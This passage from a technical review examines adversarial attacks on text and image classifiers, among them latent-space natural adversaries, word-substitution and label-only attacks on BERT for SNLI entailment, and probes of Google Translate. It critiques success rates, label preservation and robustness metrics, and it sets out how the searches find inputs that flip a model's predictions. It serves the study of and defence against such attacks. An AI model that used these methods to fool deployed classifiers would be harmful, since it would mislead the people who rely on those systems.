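Greedy search tries every permitted substitution and keeps the best one, then repeats. Beam search keeps the best eight versions of the sentence instead of one. Particle swarm optimisation evolves a population of 60 versions, which explains why it needs so many queries. All three rank versions by the classifier's probabilities.

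The choice of algorithm changed the success rate by at most three percentage points within a row, while the rate ranged from about 20% to almost 90% depending on the source of substitutes. A small query count therefore means little without knowing what the attack is allowed to change. The average query counts also leave out failed attacks, so they understate the number of queries needed to attack a whole set of sentences.

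SNLI is a favourable case for word substitution because its hypotheses are short. For a text of $W$ words with up to $T$ substitutes each, greedy search takes on the order of $W^2T$ queries. Ranking the words first, as TextFooler does, reduces this to the order of $WT$. On Yelp reviews, which are much longer, greedy search with HowNet needed 3,668 queries per success and particle swarm search needed 62,346. The formula for the latent search doesn't contain $W$, but this has no practical advantage yet because the published system handles only sentences of up to ten words.

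Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, wanted to generate adversaries in bulk as training data, so they looked for a faster method. TextFooler runs the classifier once per word to rank the words. Ranking them with a single gradient computation instead cut the time for 1,000 film reviews from 17,268 to 8,760 seconds. Unlike the fourfold speedup, this figure has a unit and a stated task. But computing the gradient requires access to the model's internals, so an attacker who can only submit queries can't use this method.

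### Attacks that see only the label

The closest current comparison is in *PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight label-only attacks against BERT on SNLI with a budget of 100 queries per example. Success rates ranged from 22.1% to 25.8%, and the attacks changed about 8% of the words. The paper's own method, also called PivotAttack, had the highest rate. It looks for a small set of words that keeps the prediction stable when other words change, then replaces the words in that set with synonyms.

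A budget of 100 queries allows one round of the latent search on text. Without a cache, iterative search would test only vectors within 0.01 of the original's latent vector, most of which probably decode to the same sentence. Hybrid search would do better because its first round covers the whole starting range, but any adversary it found might be far from the original.

A label-only attack can succeed much more often if it is allowed to change more words. In *LBA*, Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) attacked BERT on film reviews of about 20 words. They counted every query, including those used to find a first adversary, because queries cost money and a stream of similar inputs can expose an attacker. Their attack succeeded on 90.7% of reviews with 50 queries and on 93.6% with 100. TextFooler, which they allowed to see BERT's probabilities, succeeded on 13.7% and 51.9%.

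LBA has a high success rate because it starts by replacing random words with synonyms until the label changes. It then works back towards the original. It uses earlier queries to estimate which positions tend to change the label, and it checks each new version for similarity and fluency on the attacker's side before querying the model. With 100 queries, it changed 12.4% of the words on average. On film reviews of about 215 words, it had a success rate of 93.3% with a limit of 1,000 queries, which is still below the lowest estimate for iterative search on a ten-word sentence.

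Results for LeapAttack, an older label-only method, show how much the rules matter. Both groups ran it against BERT on the same collection of short film reviews, with 100 queries each. Guo and colleagues report a success rate of 93.6% with 17.0% of the words changed, while Liang and colleagues report 37.6% with 5.0% changed. The two groups trained or obtained their classifiers separately, but the most likely reason for the gap is the amount of change permitted. Iterative search has no limit on changed words and continues until the prediction changes, so comparing its success rate with either figure would not be very informative.

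Some of the additional successes may also come from changing the text's meaning. Guo's team altered 50 short film reviews using the 100-query budget, then asked ten volunteers to label the altered versions. The volunteers' labels matched the original ones in 70.4% of cases for LBA and in 62.8% to 67.5% for four other label-only attacks. The team give no figure for the unaltered reviews, which volunteers would also sometimes label differently, so the attacks didn't necessarily cause every mismatch.

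## What do the published text examples show?

Zhengli Zhao and colleagues present six adversaries for the entailment classifiers, three for each of two premises. The search guarantees only that the classifier's prediction changed. A reader still has to decide whether each new hypothesis is fluent, keeps the original's meaning, and has the same correct label. For several of the six, the correct label depends on a convention of the SNLI corpus.

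### One event or two?

The sentences "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" and "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" contradict each other if they describe the same sinking. If they may describe two different boats, both can be true, and the pair is neutral. An earlier corpus left open whether paired sentences describe the same event, and its annotators labelled a sentence about a woman carrying a bag as neutral to its own negation.

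Under SNLI's labeling convention, both sentences always describe the same event, so the sentences about boats contradict each other. Strictly applied, the convention also makes unrelated sentences contradict each other, such as "I had a sandwich for lunch today" and "Ruth Bader Ginsburg was appointed to the US Supreme Court".

*On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference* (2025) gives an example from the corpus itself. The premise is "A black race car starts up in front of a crowd of people", and the hypothesis is "A man is driving down a lonely road". All five annotators chose "contradiction", but without the convention the pair would probably be neutral. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022) cites work by Kalouli and colleagues that linked annotator disagreement to pairs whose sentences may or may not refer to the same event or person.

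### The six adversaries

In the first three rows of the table, the premise is "The man wearing blue jean shorts is grilling", and the original hypothesis is "The man is walking his dog", which contradicts it. In the last three, the premise is "The man walks among the large trees", and the original hypothesis is "The man is lost in the woods", which is neutral. The paper gives correct labels only for the original pairs, so the entries in the last two columns are a reader's judgement.

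| Classifier | New hypothesis | Published change of answer | Correct label, one event | Correct label, no convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors | The man is walking by the dog. | contradiction → entailment | contradiction | neutral |
| LSTM | The person is walking a dog. | contradiction → entailment | contradiction | neutral |
| TreeLSTM | A man is winning a race. | contradiction → neutral | contradiction | neutral |
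| Averaged word vectors | The man is lost at the woods. | contradiction → neutral | neutral | neutral |
| LSTM | The man is crying in the woods. | neutral → contradiction | neutral | neutral |
| TreeLSTM | The man is lost in a bed. | neutral → contradiction | contradiction | neutral |

The first two new answers are mistakes with or without the convention, because a premise that doesn't mention a dog can't entail a sentence about one. "The man is walking by the dog" changes the meaning somewhat, since the man now passes a dog instead of taking his own for a walk. "The person is walking a dog" stays very close to the original and only makes "man" and "his" more general.

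Even an edit this small can change the correct label. *NatLogAttack* (Zheng and Zhu, 2023) builds an attack on logical relations between sentences. One of its rules is that if a premise contradicts a hypothesis, it also contradicts any new hypothesis that entails the old one. That rule doesn't apply here, because the old hypothesis entails the new one and not the reverse. If the man is walking his dog, then a person is walking a dog, but a person walking a dog need not be the man walking his. The label stays the same only because someone who is grilling isn't walking any dog. If the premise had been "The man is walking his neighbour's dog", it would contradict the original hypothesis and entail the new one, so the LSTM's change of answer would be correct.

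"The man is crying in the woods" doesn't paraphrase the original, because crying is not the same as being lost, but the correct label is still neutral. A man can cry while he walks among trees, and the premise doesn't indicate whether he does. The LSTM's "contradiction" is therefore a mistake.

The two TreeLSTM examples are harder to judge because the right labels depend on whether SNLI's convention applies. The convention is the fairer standard, since the TreeLSTM learned from SNLI's labels. Under it, "neutral" is wrong for the race example, because a man at a grill isn't winning a race. "Contradiction" is right for the bed example, because a man walking among large trees isn't in a bed, unless it is a flower bed. Without the convention, both hypotheses could be about another occasion, so "neutral" would be right and "contradiction" would be wrong. The TreeLSTM made one mistake either way.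 Under the convention, that mistake is on the sentence about winning a race, which shares little with the original except that a man is doing something.

The remaining row, "The man is lost at the woods", has the wrong preposition, but its meaning is intact. According to the printed labels, the classifier's answer changed from contradiction to neutral. The true label is neutral, so the classifier would have been wrong about the original and right about the adversary. This conflicts with the statement in the main text that all classifiers predict the label correctly for the original examples. The two labels may be in the wrong order, since the classifier's first answer is neutral in the other rows for this premise. But the printed order could also be correct, because the classifier's test accuracy is only 62% and the definition of a natural adversary allows for a wrong first answer.

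If the printed order is right, the search accidentally corrected a wrong answer. If it is reversed, changing "in" to "at" made a correct answer wrong. This classifier averages word vectors, and the hypothesis has seven words, so the swap moves the average by only a seventh of the distance between the vectors for "in" and "at". The original must therefore have been close to the boundary between two labels.

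Three of the six examples are therefore clear mistakes on fluent sentences, all by the two weaker classifiers. The LSTM misclassifies 30% of ordinary test pairs, so an error on a fluent sentence isn't remarkable in itself. "The person is walking a dog" is a good example because it differs so little from a sentence that the LSTM got right.

### Ten sentences without a classifier

The paper also prints ten sentences generated from noise vectors near those of two originals. They aren't adversaries, because no classifier was involved. Five start from "Some dogs are running on a deserted beach", and in these one or more dogs run on a grassy field, down a hill or down a trail, or walk along a path. The other five start from the man playing an electric guitar on stage, and one of them has him playing with an elephant. All ten are grammatical, and Zhengli Zhao and colleagues describe them as semantically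 close to the originals, which is generous. Every dog sentence still has a dog moving about outdoors, but none keeps the beach, and none of the guitar sentences keeps the stage. The elephant sentence keeps the opening "A man is playing" but changes the meaning of "playing" from performing on an instrument to having fun with an animal.

Whether such changes affect the correct label depends on the premise. Given "Two dogs race along an empty shore", the sentence about the deserted beach is true and the one about the grassy field is false. Given "Two dogs chase a ball", both are neutral. SNLI hypotheses are so short that a single noun often determines the label, and in these samples the generator changes nouns most readily. A search that relies on such noun changes will often change the correct label, even at a short distance.

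### Probing Google Translate

The team call their yes-or-no test on a translation a probing function. They ran two such tests on Google Translate's English-to-German translation as it stood on 15 October 2017.

The first test asked whether the translation contains "stehen" ("to stand"). The search started from sentences about sitting and found these:

- "A man and woman sitting on the sidewalk" became "A man and woman stand on the bench".
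- "Asian women are sitting in a Restraunt" became "Asian kids are standing in a Restraunt".
- "People sitting on the floor" became "People standing on the field".

Google translated all three sentences correctly and corrected the misspelt "restaurant". "Stehen" appears in the German because people are standing in the altered English sentence. As with the man in the bed, the output changed because it should have. The team themselves conclude that such sentences don't expose weaknesses in the system, and suggest using them to help a German speaker learn English.

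The second test checked for a translation error and passed only if the English sentence contained two verbs and the translation was missing one. The paper prints four results.

| Adversary | Literal meaning of the translation | Google's translation |
|---|---|---|
| People sitting in a living room eating. | People who are sitting in a living-room meal. | Leute, die in einem Wohnzimmeressen sitzen. |
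| A man walking down a street playing. | A man who is playing along a street. | Ein Mann, der eine Straße entlang spielt. |
| A man is laughing walking down the ground. | A man is laughing on the floor. | Ein Mann lacht auf dem Boden. |
| She is cooking dressed for a wedding. | She is cooking for a wedding. | Sie kocht für eine Hochzeit. |

All four translations lose part of the English meaning. The wedding example is the best because the English is acceptable and the German is fluent but means something else, so a reader who saw only the German would have no reason to suspect a mistake. In the living-room example, the paper's own back-translation leaves out the eating, but Google actually fused "living room" and "eating" into a noun that doesn't exist. That noun still contains the letters "essen", so the test must have checked for "essen" as a separate word.

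The other two are weaker evidence. "Walking down the ground" hardly means anything, and a human translator might also have had to guess at it. In "A man walking down a street playing", the search added "playing"; the original only had elderly people walking down a city street. The translations of the originals weren't flawless either, as Google left "dim" in English when translating "People sitting in a dim restaurant eating".

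These faults don't depend on label preservation, because the test compares each translation with the English sentence that produced it. A translation of "She is cooking dressed for a wedding" that drops "dressed" is wrong whether or not that sentence means the same as the original, "She is cooking food while wearing a dress". The entailment search has no such check, because a program can't verify the correct label from the premise and hypothesis alone.

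The examples show that Google's system sometimes dropped English words that act as gerunds, but they don't support the team's inference that it often does. A search that continues until it finds a dropped verb will produce an example however rare the fault is. To estimate the frequency, one would translate a random sample of sentences with two verbs and count how many lose a verb. That estimate would describe only the system of October 2017.

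### Twenty sentence pairs and four responses

The only systematic human judgement of the text adversaries comes from a pilot study. The team randomly selected 20 premise-hypothesis pairs, generated an adversary for each against the LSTM and the TreeLSTM, and collected four responses per question.

| Target classifier | Share judged grammatical | Share judged similar to the original |
|---|---|---|
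| LSTM | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| TreeLSTM | 0.78 | 0.58 |

If every respondent judged all 20 adversaries for a classifier, each figure is based on 80 answers. But people who read the same sentence tend to agree about it, so the 80 answers contain less information than 80 independent ones. In the worst case, where respondents agree on every sentence, they contain only as much information as 20 independent answers.

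The difference in similarity is 23 percentage points. With 80 independent answers per classifier, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 9 to 37 points, and with 20 it would run from −5 to 51. So the TreeLSTM's adversaries probably did seem less similar, but how much less is unclear. For grammaticality, the difference is 8 points, and even with 80 independent answers per classifier the interval would run from −4 to 20. The study therefore provides no good evidence that one classifier's adversaries were more grammatical than the other's. It does support the claim that most of the sentences were grammatical, although the share for the LSTM could plausibly lie between 65% and 95% if there were only 20 independent answers.

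The similarity question, "Is it similar to the original?", is also poorly worded. Morris, Lifland and colleagues point out in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) that people may call two sentences similar because they differ in only a few words, even if their meanings differ. The sentences about boats in the Pacific and the Atlantic would pass such a test. Morris and colleagues recommend asking people to rate from 1 to 5 whether the changes preserve the meaning, and accepting a sentence only if its average rating is at least 4. Even with the lenient wording, 42% of the answers about the TreeLSTM's adversaries were "no".

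Neither of the published questions was about the label, so the responses can't show how often the classifiers made a mistake. To measure this, the respondents could have read each premise with its new hypothesis, without seeing the classifier's answer, and chosen between entailment, neutral and contradiction. That would have taken 40 judgements from each person.

### What the paper leaves out

Zhengli Zhao and colleagues computed average adversary distances from 1,260 test sentences and three classifiers, so they may have generated up to 3,780 text adversaries. They print six entailment examples and don't say how they chose them. Their pilot study used randomly selected instances, but the paper doesn't include those sentences. A random sample of even 50 adversaries, with human labels, would be more informative than examples picked to illustrate the method.

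The paper also gives no success rate for text. Such a rate would depend on how far the search is allowed to go, and the paper doesn't state the hybrid search's starting range or miss limit.

The text experiments also lack a comparison with another attack. For images, the team asked people to compare its adversaries with those of the fast gradient sign method, and 78% of the answers picked the team's as the more natural changes. For text, the team compares its method with word erasure and replacement only when discussing earlier research, where it says that erasing words often damages a sentence. An obvious baseline would have been to replace one random word of the hypothesis with another that fits the context, until the classifier's answer changed. Without such a baseline, it isn't clear how much the autoencoder, generator and inverter add beyond simple substitution.

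### The authors' reply on changed labels

The team notes that the fast gradient sign method also changes the class at large $\epsilon$. They also argue that when their own adversaries seem to change class, the classifier needed a much more substantial change before it gave a different answer, and that this makes the method useful for evaluating classifiers.

The comparison leaves out how each method sets the size of the change. A researcher who uses the gradient method picks $\epsilon$ in advance, and can pick a value at which no picture changes class. The latent search increases the distance until the prediction changes, so it goes furthest with the classifiers that are hardest to fool. For sentences, there may also be no safe distance to pick. An image can change by an arbitrarily small amount, but changing a sentence means changing at least one word, perhaps "woods" to "bed".

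As for the other argument, suppose a classifier always gives the correct label. Its answer changes only when the correct label changes, so it correctly labels every adversary the search finds for it. Better classifiers should generally come closer to this, and will then label a larger share of their adversaries correctly. The reply may still justify using the distance as a score for comparing classifiers, which is a separate question. But accepting it means accepting that an individual adversary needn't be a mistake, and the examples are then least informative about the best classifiers.

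Song and colleagues avoided part of this difficulty for images by giving their generator the intended class before the search. A sentence generator could work the same way if it took the premise and a label as inputs, but the ARAE here takes neither and is trained only to produce sentences that resemble those in SNLI.

### Label preservation in later attacks

Attacks that replace words with synonyms are supposed to preserve a sentence's meaning. When Morris and colleagues asked people whether the changes had done so, TextFooler's sentences averaged 3.28 out of 5 and those of an older attack, GeneticAttack, averaged 2.70. In one film review, TextFooler changed a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier's label changed from positive to negative, and many readers would also call the altered review negative.

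They then tightened TextFooler's limits by requiring a much closer match between each word and its replacement and between the original and altered sentences, and by adding a grammar checker. People now agreed on average that the altered film reviews kept their meaning. On SNLI, the success rate against BERT fell from 94.5% to 7.2%. Strict limits also exclude some good adversaries, and the team ran no human evaluation on SNLI, so we can't tell from this drop how many of the earlier successes were invalid. Some of the remaining adversaries were convincing. For example, BERT changed its answer from negative to positive when "film" became "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd".

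Zheng and Zhu measured valid successes on SNLI directly. At least three workers labelled each adversary, and an attack counted as a success only if it changed the classifier's prediction and the majority of workers chose the intended label. Against BERT, five earlier word-level attacks had success rates between 19.9% and 34.5% by this measure, with TextFooler the highest. Zheng and Zhu's own attack reached 35.7%, a small improvement for a method designed to preserve the label by using logical relations to choose edits.

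One reason may be that the rules don't always hold. Zheng and Zhu assume that a neutral hypothesis stays neutral when it is made more specific. "The man walks among the large trees" is neutral to "The man is lost", but under SNLI's convention it contradicts the more specific "The man is lost in a bed". They do recognise other limits, and their attack never turns a contradiction into a neutral pair because SNLI's contradictions may be about unrelated events. The TreeLSTM went from contradiction to neutral in the example of the man winning a race.

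More recent attacks haven't solved the problem. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) reports an attack that did well on automatic measures but badly with human judges. The judges found that 7% of the altered texts kept the original meaning, 63% changed it and 30% were nonsensical. The attack used a language model to suggest replacement words that fit the context, and an antonym often fits as well as a synonym. All the judged texts came from a fact-checking dataset, and 96% of them targeted a classifier trained to resist attacks, so the figures may be worse than for an easier target.

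Guo and colleagues' volunteer study lacked a baseline, but they report one for film reviews using GPT-4o, which classified 91.5% of the unaltered reviews correctly. It classified 66.2% correctly when the reviews were altered by their attack, LBA, and between 60.6% and 66.1% for the four other label-only attacks. Ordinary disagreement about reviews therefore explains only a small part of the mismatches. But GPT-4o is itself a classifier, so the altered words may have misled it in some reviews whose meaning hadn't changed. It also judged only 38.0% of LBA's reviews to be fluent, the best result of the five attacks.

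Some researchers now measure how often rewriting preserves a text's label before they run the attack, which makes the attack's success rate much more informative. *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* (2026) uses a language model to rewrite claims with persuasion techniques. An annotator judged whether the rewritten claims were still true or false as before, and the researchers kept only the 15 of 23 techniques that preserved the label in more than 80% of cases. The average preservation rate for those 15 was 90.2%. Among the claims that failed the check, fewer than 1.5% had switched between true and false, so nearly all the others had become too unclear to judge.

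For entailment, language models can generate text for a label chosen in advance, as Song and colleagues did with images. *Learning What to Fail On* (2026) gives the model an SNLI premise and a desired label and asks for a one-sentence hypothesis that fits. If the target classifier gives a different label, either the classifier or the language model is wrong, so somebody still has to check the hypothesis. *VAULT* (2025) has other language models do the checking and keeps a hypothesis only if they all accept its label. In most of the reported comparisons, classifiers trained on the filtered hypotheses did slightly better than those trained on unfiltered ones. In one comparison, accuracy on a set of deliberately difficult pairs was 80.3% with the filter and 79.5% without it. Requiring a unanimous vote removes many bad labels, but not those where all the models make the same mistake.

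Stating the intended label also lets researchers look for the opposite failure, in which the correct label changes but the classifier's prediction doesn't. Zheng and Zhu ran such attacks on SNLI. When they turned entailment pairs into neutral ones, human labels confirmed that 57.5% of the attacks on BERT succeeded, and successful attacks took about three queries on average. In one of their examples against RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, the premise is "Many aliens drank some coke", and the hypothesis changes from "Many aliens drank some soda" to "Many aliens drank some alcohol". This turns an entailment into a contradiction, but RoBERTa still predicts "entailment". Zhengli Zhao's search may well decode such sentences as it moves outward, but it discards every sentence that leaves the prediction unchanged.

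## What do the distance found, and a search that finds nothing, say about robustness?

Zhengli Zhao and colleagues use the adversary distance to score a classifier's robustness. They consider a classifier more robust if changing its answer requires a longer step through the noise space. To compare classifiers, they ran the hybrid search against each one on the same inputs, averaged the distances, and counted how often each classifier's adversary was the most distant.

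| Classifier | Average $\Delta z$ | Share of inputs with the largest $\Delta z$ | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment, averaged word vectors | 0.12 | 15% | 62.04% |
| Entailment, LSTM | 0.14 | 18% | 69.60% |
| Entailment, TreeLSTM | 0.26 | 66% | 89.04% |
| Digits, random forest | 1.24 | 22% | 90.45% |
| Digits, LeNet | 1.61 | 78% | 98.71% |

The entailment rows cover 1,260 test sentences, and the digit rows cover 100 images, ten of each digit. In both tasks, the search had to go farther to change the answers of the more accurate classifiers.

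The TreeLSTM clearly leads, with the largest distance for two thirds of the sentences. Three equally robust classifiers would each have it about a third of the time, so a few extreme cases can't explain the TreeLSTM's higher average. It is hard to tell from this count which of the other two classifiers is more robust. Their shares correspond to about 189 and 227 sentences, and if both were equally likely to lead, a gap this large would occur by chance about 7% of the time. The team report a significance level below 0.0005, which the difference between these two counts doesn't reach.

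Even a clear ranking of three classifiers is weak evidence for a general relation between distance and accuracy, because three distances in random order would match the order of the accuracies one time in six. The team gathered broader evidence on digit images. They trained networks with one hidden layer of between 2 and 1,024 neurons, and the average distance followed a similar trend to the accuracy. The same happened when they varied dropout, which switches off a random share of the neurons during training. They also found a strong correlation between accuracy and average distance across 80 classifiers that differed in layer sizes, regularization and amount of training data. They concluded that the distance can be used to evaluate classifiers without labelled data, but they tested such a wide range of classifiers only on digits.

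### Accuracy and resistance to error

The team claim that the distance estimates a classifier's accuracy and that it measures robustness. Their evidence for the second claim is largely the first. According to the caption of their results, larger distances mean stronger robustness, "as is demonstrated by higher test accuracy". If accuracy is the proof of robustness, anyone who already knows a classifier's accuracy learns nothing more from the distance.

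A perfect classifier shows why the two claims need separate evidence, because the search can find an adversary even for it, wherever the correct label changes. Suppose a classifier labels the original sentence correctly. Leaving aside the inaccuracy of the search, its adversary distance is

$$\Delta z = \min(d_{\text{mistake}},\, d_{\text{change}}).$$

Here $d_{\text{mistake}}$ is the distance to the nearest sentence that has the same correct label as the original but gets a different answer from the classifier, and $d_{\text{change}}$ is the distance to the nearest sentence whose correct label and answer both differ from the original's. For a perfect classifier, $d_{\text{mistake}}$ is infinite, so the adversary distance depends only on where the correct label changes.

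For example, suppose the correct label changes at a distance of 0.20 from the original.

- Classifier A is always right, so its adversary distance is 0.20.
- Classifier B misreads a harmless rewording at 0.12, so its adversary distance is 0.12.
- Classifier C overlooks the change of meaning and keeps its old answer until 0.40, so its adversary distance is 0.40.

C gets the best score, although it is wrong about every sentence between 0.20 and 0.40 and A is wrong about none of them. A classifier that always answers "contradiction" would score even better because it has no adversaries, but it would be right only about a third of the time.

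This also suggests why distance and accuracy rise together. A poor classifier gets so many sentences wrong that one of them is usually close by. Training removes the nearby mistakes, so the distance grows until it reaches the point where the correct label changes. Beyond that point, a larger distance is a bad sign. Nobody knows where that point lies for the entailment sentences, but the TreeLSTM probably reached it at least once, when the search changed a sentence about a man lost in the woods to one that has him in a bed.

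The average distance is also harder to interpret if it includes sentences that the classifier got wrong from the start. The classifier with averaged word vectors gets 38% of ordinary test pairs wrong, and Zhengli Zhao and colleagues don't say that they excluded such pairs. For these pairs, the distance measures how far the search must go before the wrong answer changes, and a short distance is hardly a sign of weakness.

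### What else the distance depends on

Each reported distance is an upper bound on the true minimum distance, so comparing two of them doesn't determine which model's nearest adversary is closer. The TreeLSTM's nearest adversary could be closer than the LSTM's but lie in a narrow range of directions that random steps rarely hit. The average distances, 0.26 for the TreeLSTM and 0.14 for the LSTM, do show that random sampling finds adversaries for the TreeLSTM less easily, but this depends on how common adversaries are as well as how near they are.

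The distance also depends on the generator. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, consider it much more meaningful to limit distance in a latent space than to limit pixel distance. Human judgements are consistent with this. When people compared the two adversaries for each of 20 digits, 87% of their answers named the random forest's as closer to the original, and the random forest's adversaries also had the shorter average distance.

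Two generators can produce the same sentences with the same probabilities and still space them differently. For example, a generator could first twist the noise space, turning vectors of length 10.1 farther around the origin than vectors of length 10. The noise is still Gaussian after the twist, but many neighbouring vectors end up far apart. A distance such as 0.14 is therefore useful only for comparing classifiers on the same sentences, with the same generator, inverter and search settings. Even then, a different generator might change the ranking.

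The two versions of the paper give some idea of how unstable the numbers are. The highest of the three entailment averages rose from 0.17 in the first version to 0.26 in the published one, while the other two stayed at 0.12 and 0.14. The team changed both the inverter's training and the search between versions, but they don't explain why only one average changed.

#### How close together are the sentences?

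A typical Gaussian vector of 100 numbers has a length of about 10, so the text adversaries are only 1% to 3% of that length away from their starting points. For the digits, whose noise vectors have 64 numbers and a typical length of 8, the distances are 16% and 20% of the typical length.

These percentages would be wrong if the program rescaled the noise vectors, but the paper describes no such step. Jake Zhao and colleagues rescale the encoder's codes and keep each number in the generator's output between −1 and 1, but neither affects the noise vectors. The percentages also assume that the inverter returns vectors of typical length. If their length were 1, a step of 0.14 would be 14% of it. Anyone with the trained model can check both assumptions by looking for a rescaling step in the code and printing the average length of the inverter's output vectors.

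Taken at face value, the percentages mean that a very small step is enough to reach a different sentence with a different prediction. The short distances show that the search usually starts close to the boundary of a sentence's region, but they don't show that the sentences are densely packed, each with a tiny region. In high dimensions, a region can be large and still have a boundary close to almost every point inside it. For example, a ten-word string from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has $10^{40}$ possible forms. If that many sentences shared a 100-dimensional ball of radius 10 equally, each would have the volume of a ball of radius about 4. Half of the points in that smaller ball lie within 0.03 of its surface.

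For text, this sets a minimum distance. Unless the round trip through the autoencoder has already changed the prediction, no adversary can be closer than the nearest noise vector that decodes to a different sentence. This minimum is the same for all classifiers. If it averaged 0.10, for example, the part of the distance that reflects the classifier would be 0.02, 0.04 and 0.16, and the TreeLSTM's figure would be eight times the lowest instead of about twice the lowest. The number of different sentences that lie closer than the adversary would be a more informative score, because it would show how many rewordings left the classifier's answer unchanged.

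### Are natural adversaries ordinary errors?

We would expect the correlation between distance and accuracy if natural adversaries simply caused the kind of mistake that a test set measures. Stutz and colleagues argue this for images. Their on-manifold adversarial examples lie on the manifold of natural images and keep their correct label. To ensure this, the team trained a separate generative model for each class. Since such images could have occurred in the data, they conclude that errors on them are ordinary generalization errors, meaning mistakes on new inputs from the same source as the training data.

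They tested this by training networks on between 250 and 40,000 images. One dataset was the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, which a program shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated, so the researchers knew the manifold exactly. With more training data, test error fell and attacks along the manifold succeeded less often, but the success rate of ordinary pixel attacks hardly changed. Test error and the success of attacks along the manifold were less closely related for pictures of clothing, where the generative models approximated the manifold less well. For photographs of faces, most of the generated adversaries weren't very realistic, but networks trained on more data still resisted them better.

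However, a low test error doesn't guarantee that such attacks will fail. In *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022) trained the same type of digit classifier in four ways. Their latent attack uses gradients to change the input of a generative model, and their pixel attack uses gradients to change the image itself. The table gives each classifier's accuracy.

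| Training | Unaltered images | Pixel attack | Latent attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.82% | 3.92% | 10.74% |
| With pixel adversaries | 98.73% | 95.51% | 15.53% |
| With latent adversaries | 98.63% | 2.11% | 96.78% |
| With both | 98.45% | 95.70% | 96.03% |

All four classifiers are about equally accurate on unaltered images, but their accuracy under latent attack ranges from 11% to 97%. The standard classifier makes a mistake on roughly one test image in 85, yet the attack finds a mistake near almost nine images in ten. Even if these are all ordinary errors, the test error rate doesn't measure how close such errors are to a typical image.

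This doesn't contradict the experiments of Stutz and colleagues, because they varied the amount of data, while Xiao and colleagues varied the training method. The 80 digit classifiers that Zhengli Zhao and colleagues tested differed in size, regularization and amount of data, and the paper mentions none that were trained on adversaries. If Zhao's team had included the four classifiers in the table, the distances would probably have varied widely among classifiers with nearly the same accuracy. The distance would then have measured something that accuracy doesn't, which supports its use as a robustness score. But it would also have been a poor substitute for labelled test data, which weakens the team's other claim.

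Xiao and colleagues gave the generator the intended digit to preserve the label, but a generator can still draw a digit badly, which weakens their figures. They also tested the latent-trained classifier on images from the same kind of generator that supplied its training adversaries, so its 97% may come partly from having trained on similar images.

Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, avoided both problems by using a task in which a program can compute the correct label. Each image shows a curve drawn from a vector of random numbers, and the classifier must decide whether the curve crosses itself. After each change to the vector, the program drew the new curve and recomputed its label. The classifier, trained on 66 million images, was 98.75% accurate. The most effective latent attack reduced its accuracy only to 94.8%, while a barely visible pixel attack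 reduced it to 12.86%.

A stronger latent attack didn't always produce more mistakes. Larger steps changed the correct label more often, but could also make the curve easier to classify. A search that compares only predictions, as the entailment search does, would have counted many of those label changes as successes.

The remaining mistakes were mostly on hard images. Of the ordinary test images that the classifier got wrong, 53% were so close to the true boundary between classes that a tiny latent step would change their correct label, compared with 6% of all test images. The errors from the latent attack also tended to be closer to the boundary than typical images. Kindermans and Staats call such errors excusable. They point out that Stutz and colleagues treated the classes as separate manifolds, which left no boundary for measuring an image's difficulty.

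The latent attack raised the error rate only about fourfold on the curves but made the standard digit classifier misclassify most images. The amount of training data and the step size may explain some of the difference. The generator may matter too, because the program for the curves defines the manifold exactly, while a learned generator can produce images unlike any real data. The sentence generator is also learned, and many of its random samples make little sense. Some natural text adversaries may therefore be odd sentences that a test set would never contain.

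### What an empty search rules out

If a shell is empty or a hybrid search ends without an adversary, how much we can conclude about robustness depends on the number of samples.

Suppose a share $p$ of the noise vectors in a shell are adversaries, under whatever distribution the search draws from. The chance that 100 independent vectors all miss them is $(1-p)^{100}$. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper limit:

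$$(1 - p)^{100} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/100} \approx 0.03.$$

If adversaries made up more than 3% of the shell, a search round would have less than a 5% chance of finding none, but it could easily miss them if they made up a smaller share.

| Share of adversaries | Chance that 100 vectors miss them all | Chance that 5,000 vectors miss them all |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 5% | practically zero |
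| 1% | 37% | practically zero |
| 0.1% | 90% | 0.7% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 61% |

For $n$ samples without a hit, the 95% upper limit on the share of hits is roughly $3/n$, so ruling out a share of 0.01% takes about 30,000 samples. If the search finds no hits in 25 shells in a row, the 2,500 samples together limit the average share across the shells to about 0.12%, but the share in a single shell could be higher. The limit that holds for all 25 shells at once with 95% confidence is about 6% per shell.

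The limit applies to noise vectors, not sentences. A hundred vectors might decode to only five different sentences, so the classifier may have passed only five tests. An ordinary rewording that occupies 0.01% of the shell will almost certainly not appear among a hundred samples.

A limit of 3% is some reassurance if inputs arrive by chance, but an attacker can search for the rare failures. Kindermans and Staats cite a theorem by Gilmer and colleagues that, roughly, if Gaussian noise often causes errors at some distance, there are also errors at a smaller distance that random noise is unlikely to reveal. In their own pixel experiments, a gradient attack was much more effective than random noise of the same size.

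For text, caching the model's predictions reduces the queries needed to lower the limit, because many vectors can decode to the same sentence. If a million vectors from the region decoded to 3,000 different sentences, and all of these kept the original prediction, 3,000 queries would lower the limit to about three in a million.

### The neighbourhood as a set of sentences

A certificate is a proof that covers every point in a region, including those that nobody has sampled. For the noise space, it would establish that

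$$f(D(G(\tilde z))) = f(x) \quad \text{for every } \tilde z \text{ with } \|\tilde z - z'\| \le r.$$

Queries at individual noise vectors can't prove this, because infinitely many vectors remain untested. But the classifier reads only sentences, so the condition really concerns the set

$$S_r(x) = \{\, D(G(\tilde z)) : \|\tilde z - z'\| \le r \,\}.$$

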